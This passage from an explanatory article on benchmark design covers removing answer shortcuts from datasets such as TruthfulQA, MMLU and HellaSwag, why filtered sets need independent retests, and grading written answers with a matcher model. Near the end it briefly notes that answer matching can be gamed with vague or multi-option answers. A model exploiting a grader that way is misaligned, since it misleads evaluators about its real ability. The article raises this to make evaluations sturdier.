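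Builders should compare the share of items kept in each category, and set a separate removal limit for each category if the shares differ too much. Namjoo and colleagues report that all 37 TruthfulQA categories kept at least one pair. This is a weak check, because one pair provides almost no information about a model's knowledge of a subject. Their comparison of the benchmark's two broad question types is more reassuring, since 56% of the adversarial pairs and 65% of the others remained.

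The effect on model rankings is harder to judge. Audit-Prune's rank correlation of 0.915 is lower than the average of 0.961 for a separate set of 50 random subsets, though 8% of those subsets scored lower still. Namjoo and colleagues treat the similar rankings as a sign that the cleaned benchmark still works. But if some models had gained more than others from the shortcut, a successful repair should change the ranking. A high correlation shows only that users can expect similar conclusions from the new version, and those conclusions may still be wrong.

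*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) reports removing 43% of MMLU with almost no change in the ranking of models. The stable ranking is a good reason to use the smaller version to save computation. It is weak evidence that the removed items were distorting the results, because removing items at random can also leave a ranking nearly unchanged.

The choice of model used for filtering can change how the evaluated models rank, as *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found. The filtered set can also be unfairly hard for systems built on the same pretrained model as the filter. RECON may have a mild version of this problem, because the three models that screened its questions are also among the systems it compares.

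### Testing a repaired dataset

A dataset filtered with a check will tend to pass that check, whether or not the repair worked. Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 four-option items that contain no shortcuts and gets 250 right. If the builder deletes those 250 and repeats exactly the same run, the model will score 0%, and the dataset will look much better even though it had no shortcuts to remove.

Moharir and colleagues therefore describe the score their models get on the filtered RECON questions without the case files as "a downward-biased floor by construction, not an independent baseline". The same applies to the AUC of 0.528 for TruthfulQA, because Audit-Prune kept removing pairs until the AUC was that low.

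A useful retest needs a different solver from the one used for filtering, preferably from another model family and with a different method. If the builder filtered with a prompted model, the retest should include a trained one. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their probe on the filtered VSI-Bench. They recommend doing so before anyone releases a refined version, because removing questions can create new patterns among the remaining answers.

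Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, the cleaned part of HellaSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag itself. They take the higher score as a sign of how hard it is to remove shortcuts, but the repair may instead have exposed a shortcut that was already there. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, so a classifier that had learned to recognise correct endings would lose fewer points to faulty keys. BenchMarker also found grammatical mismatches in 79% of GoldenSwag items, up from 68% in HellaSwag.

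The second version of TruthfulQA also closed one shortcut, but solvers could still find many of the answers. A language model using the odd-one-out tricks could solve about 57% of the original version, and Chandak and colleagues' options-only classifier reached 66% on the new one. The two solvers are too different for these scores to show that the problem got worse, and the classifier probably also used some knowledge of the subject.

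### Grading written answers instead

Chandak and colleagues think builders should remove the answer options rather than keep trying to perfect them. In their alternative, answer matching, a model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then judges whether this answer means the same thing as the correct one, without having to solve the question itself.

They first tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They used Scott's π to measure how well each model's grades agreed with the program's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher, which is given the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is hundreds of times larger, reached 0.98 with the correct answer but only 0.72 without it.

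Multiple choice scored only 0.26 on the same scale because success at choosing an answer often did not match success at producing one. Most of the disagreements were problems that the model got right only when it could see the options. The low score does not reflect grading errors, since a program can tell exactly which option a model chose.

Researchers graded answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by hand. Recent language models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Both the models and the graders worked from the official answers, so this shows that models can compare two answers, not that the official answers are correct.

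In a comparison of 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice. When given options, models often solved the problem first and then wrote more text trying to fit their answer to one of them. Generating this extra text cost more than running a small matching model.

The biggest drawback of removing the answer options is that many questions become unusable, because they make sense only with the options or have several good answers without them. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. Belebele would have the same problem. For example, its question about which feature of insects the passage does *not* mention as affected by flight has endless correct answers without the choices. Converting Belebele would also require a matcher that works in all 122 language variants, and the evidence for reliable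 matching comes from English benchmarks.

Answer matching can also be gamed in new ways, such as by writing a vague answer or listing several possibilities so that the matcher might accept one. Chandak and colleagues did not test this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only on written answers.

Replacing the options with written answers in a reading comprehension dataset removes the cues in the options, but a model that already knows the answer still does not need the passage, as GPT-5's results on HotpotQA show. Builders therefore still have to test the questions with the passages hidden.
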